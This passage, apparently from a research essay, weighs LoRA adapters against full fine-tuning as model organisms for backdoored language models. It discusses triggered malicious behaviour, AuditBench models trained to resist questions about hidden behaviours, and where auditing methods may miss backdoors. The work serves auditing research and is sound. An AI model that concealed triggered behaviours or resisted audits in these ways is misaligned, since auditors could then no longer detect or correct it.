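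Neither experiment used a trigger. In backdoor training, a general change of character would raise the error on all the normal answers, so training favours confining the change to triggered prompts. The model could still learn to become a malicious character after the trigger, when the researcher meant to teach one particular habit. Measuring only trigger success by counting a fixed phrase, as in the tests of the Gemma adapters, wouldn't reveal this. Researchers could check for it by asking triggered questions unrelated to the training data and comparing the answers from LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same trigger success rate.

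### When an adapter is good enough

The practical case for adapters is strong. They take so little compute to train that Goel and colleagues could train thousands, and researchers can include the matched controls and repeat runs that many backdoor studies lack. The files are small enough to share, and the researchers know the trigger, the training data and which matrices could change. People also distribute ordinary fine-tunes as adapters, so for an auditor who screens those, a backdoored adapter is an example of the real problem.

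Adapter-based models can also be made harder to audit. The models in *AuditBench* initially often disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked directly, so the researchers froze the adapter that contained the behaviour, trained a second one to make the model resist such questions, and added the two together. They also varied how they taught each behaviour, because the training method can affect how hard a model is to audit. According to Szablewski and colleagues, however, the benchmark doesn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant across versions, so differences in difficulty may partly reflect differences in strength.

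Some objections to adapters are more serious than others. Narrow data and a high share of triggered examples affect full fine-tunes just as much, and researchers can reduce both problems by mixing the triggered examples into a large, varied dataset and then checking that the backdoor still works. But more data can't undo a restriction on which weights are trained. An attention-only adapter leaves every MLP weight unchanged however varied its training data is, whereas ordinary training could change them all.

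Whether this matters depends on the claim:

| Claim | Is an adapter-based model enough? |
|---|---|
| A certain method can miss a backdoor | Yes, one well-tested counterexample is enough |
| Training only attention can produce a certain triggered behaviour | Yes, if the behaviour stays absent without the trigger |
| A detector works on adapters that people share | Yes, if the test adapters resemble the shared ones in rank, trained matrices and data |
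| One auditing method is generally better than another | No, the order has to hold across several training recipes |
| Natural behaviours are stored mainly in attention or in the MLPs | No, the restriction itself decides which weights can change |
| Safety training would remove a natural behaviour | No, removal also depends on the optimiser and the rest of the recipe |

Interpreting a method's failure on an adapter takes as much care as interpreting a success. A method that can't find a backdoor in a full fine-tune on narrow data will probably struggle with subtler cases. But a method may miss a backdoor in a reader-only adapter just because it decodes writers, and it could still work well on models in which training changed all the weights.

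Researchers could test the effect of restricted training by teaching one base model the same triggered behaviour in five ways: with an attention-only adapter, an MLP-only adapter, an adapter on all matrices, a full fine-tune, and a small share of triggered examples mixed into an ordinary stage of post-training. Each version would need a matching control, and all five would need to show the behaviour at similar rates when the trigger is present and at similar rates when it is absent. If auditing methods ranked the same on every version, the adapters would be adequate for comparing methods on that kind of behaviour, even if they exaggerated the success rates. If the ranking changed only on the attention-only or MLP-only version, restricting the matrices would be the likely cause. If the three adapters and the full fine-tune agreed with each other but not with the version from ordinary post-training,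 the separate training stage and its narrow data would be the bigger problem.
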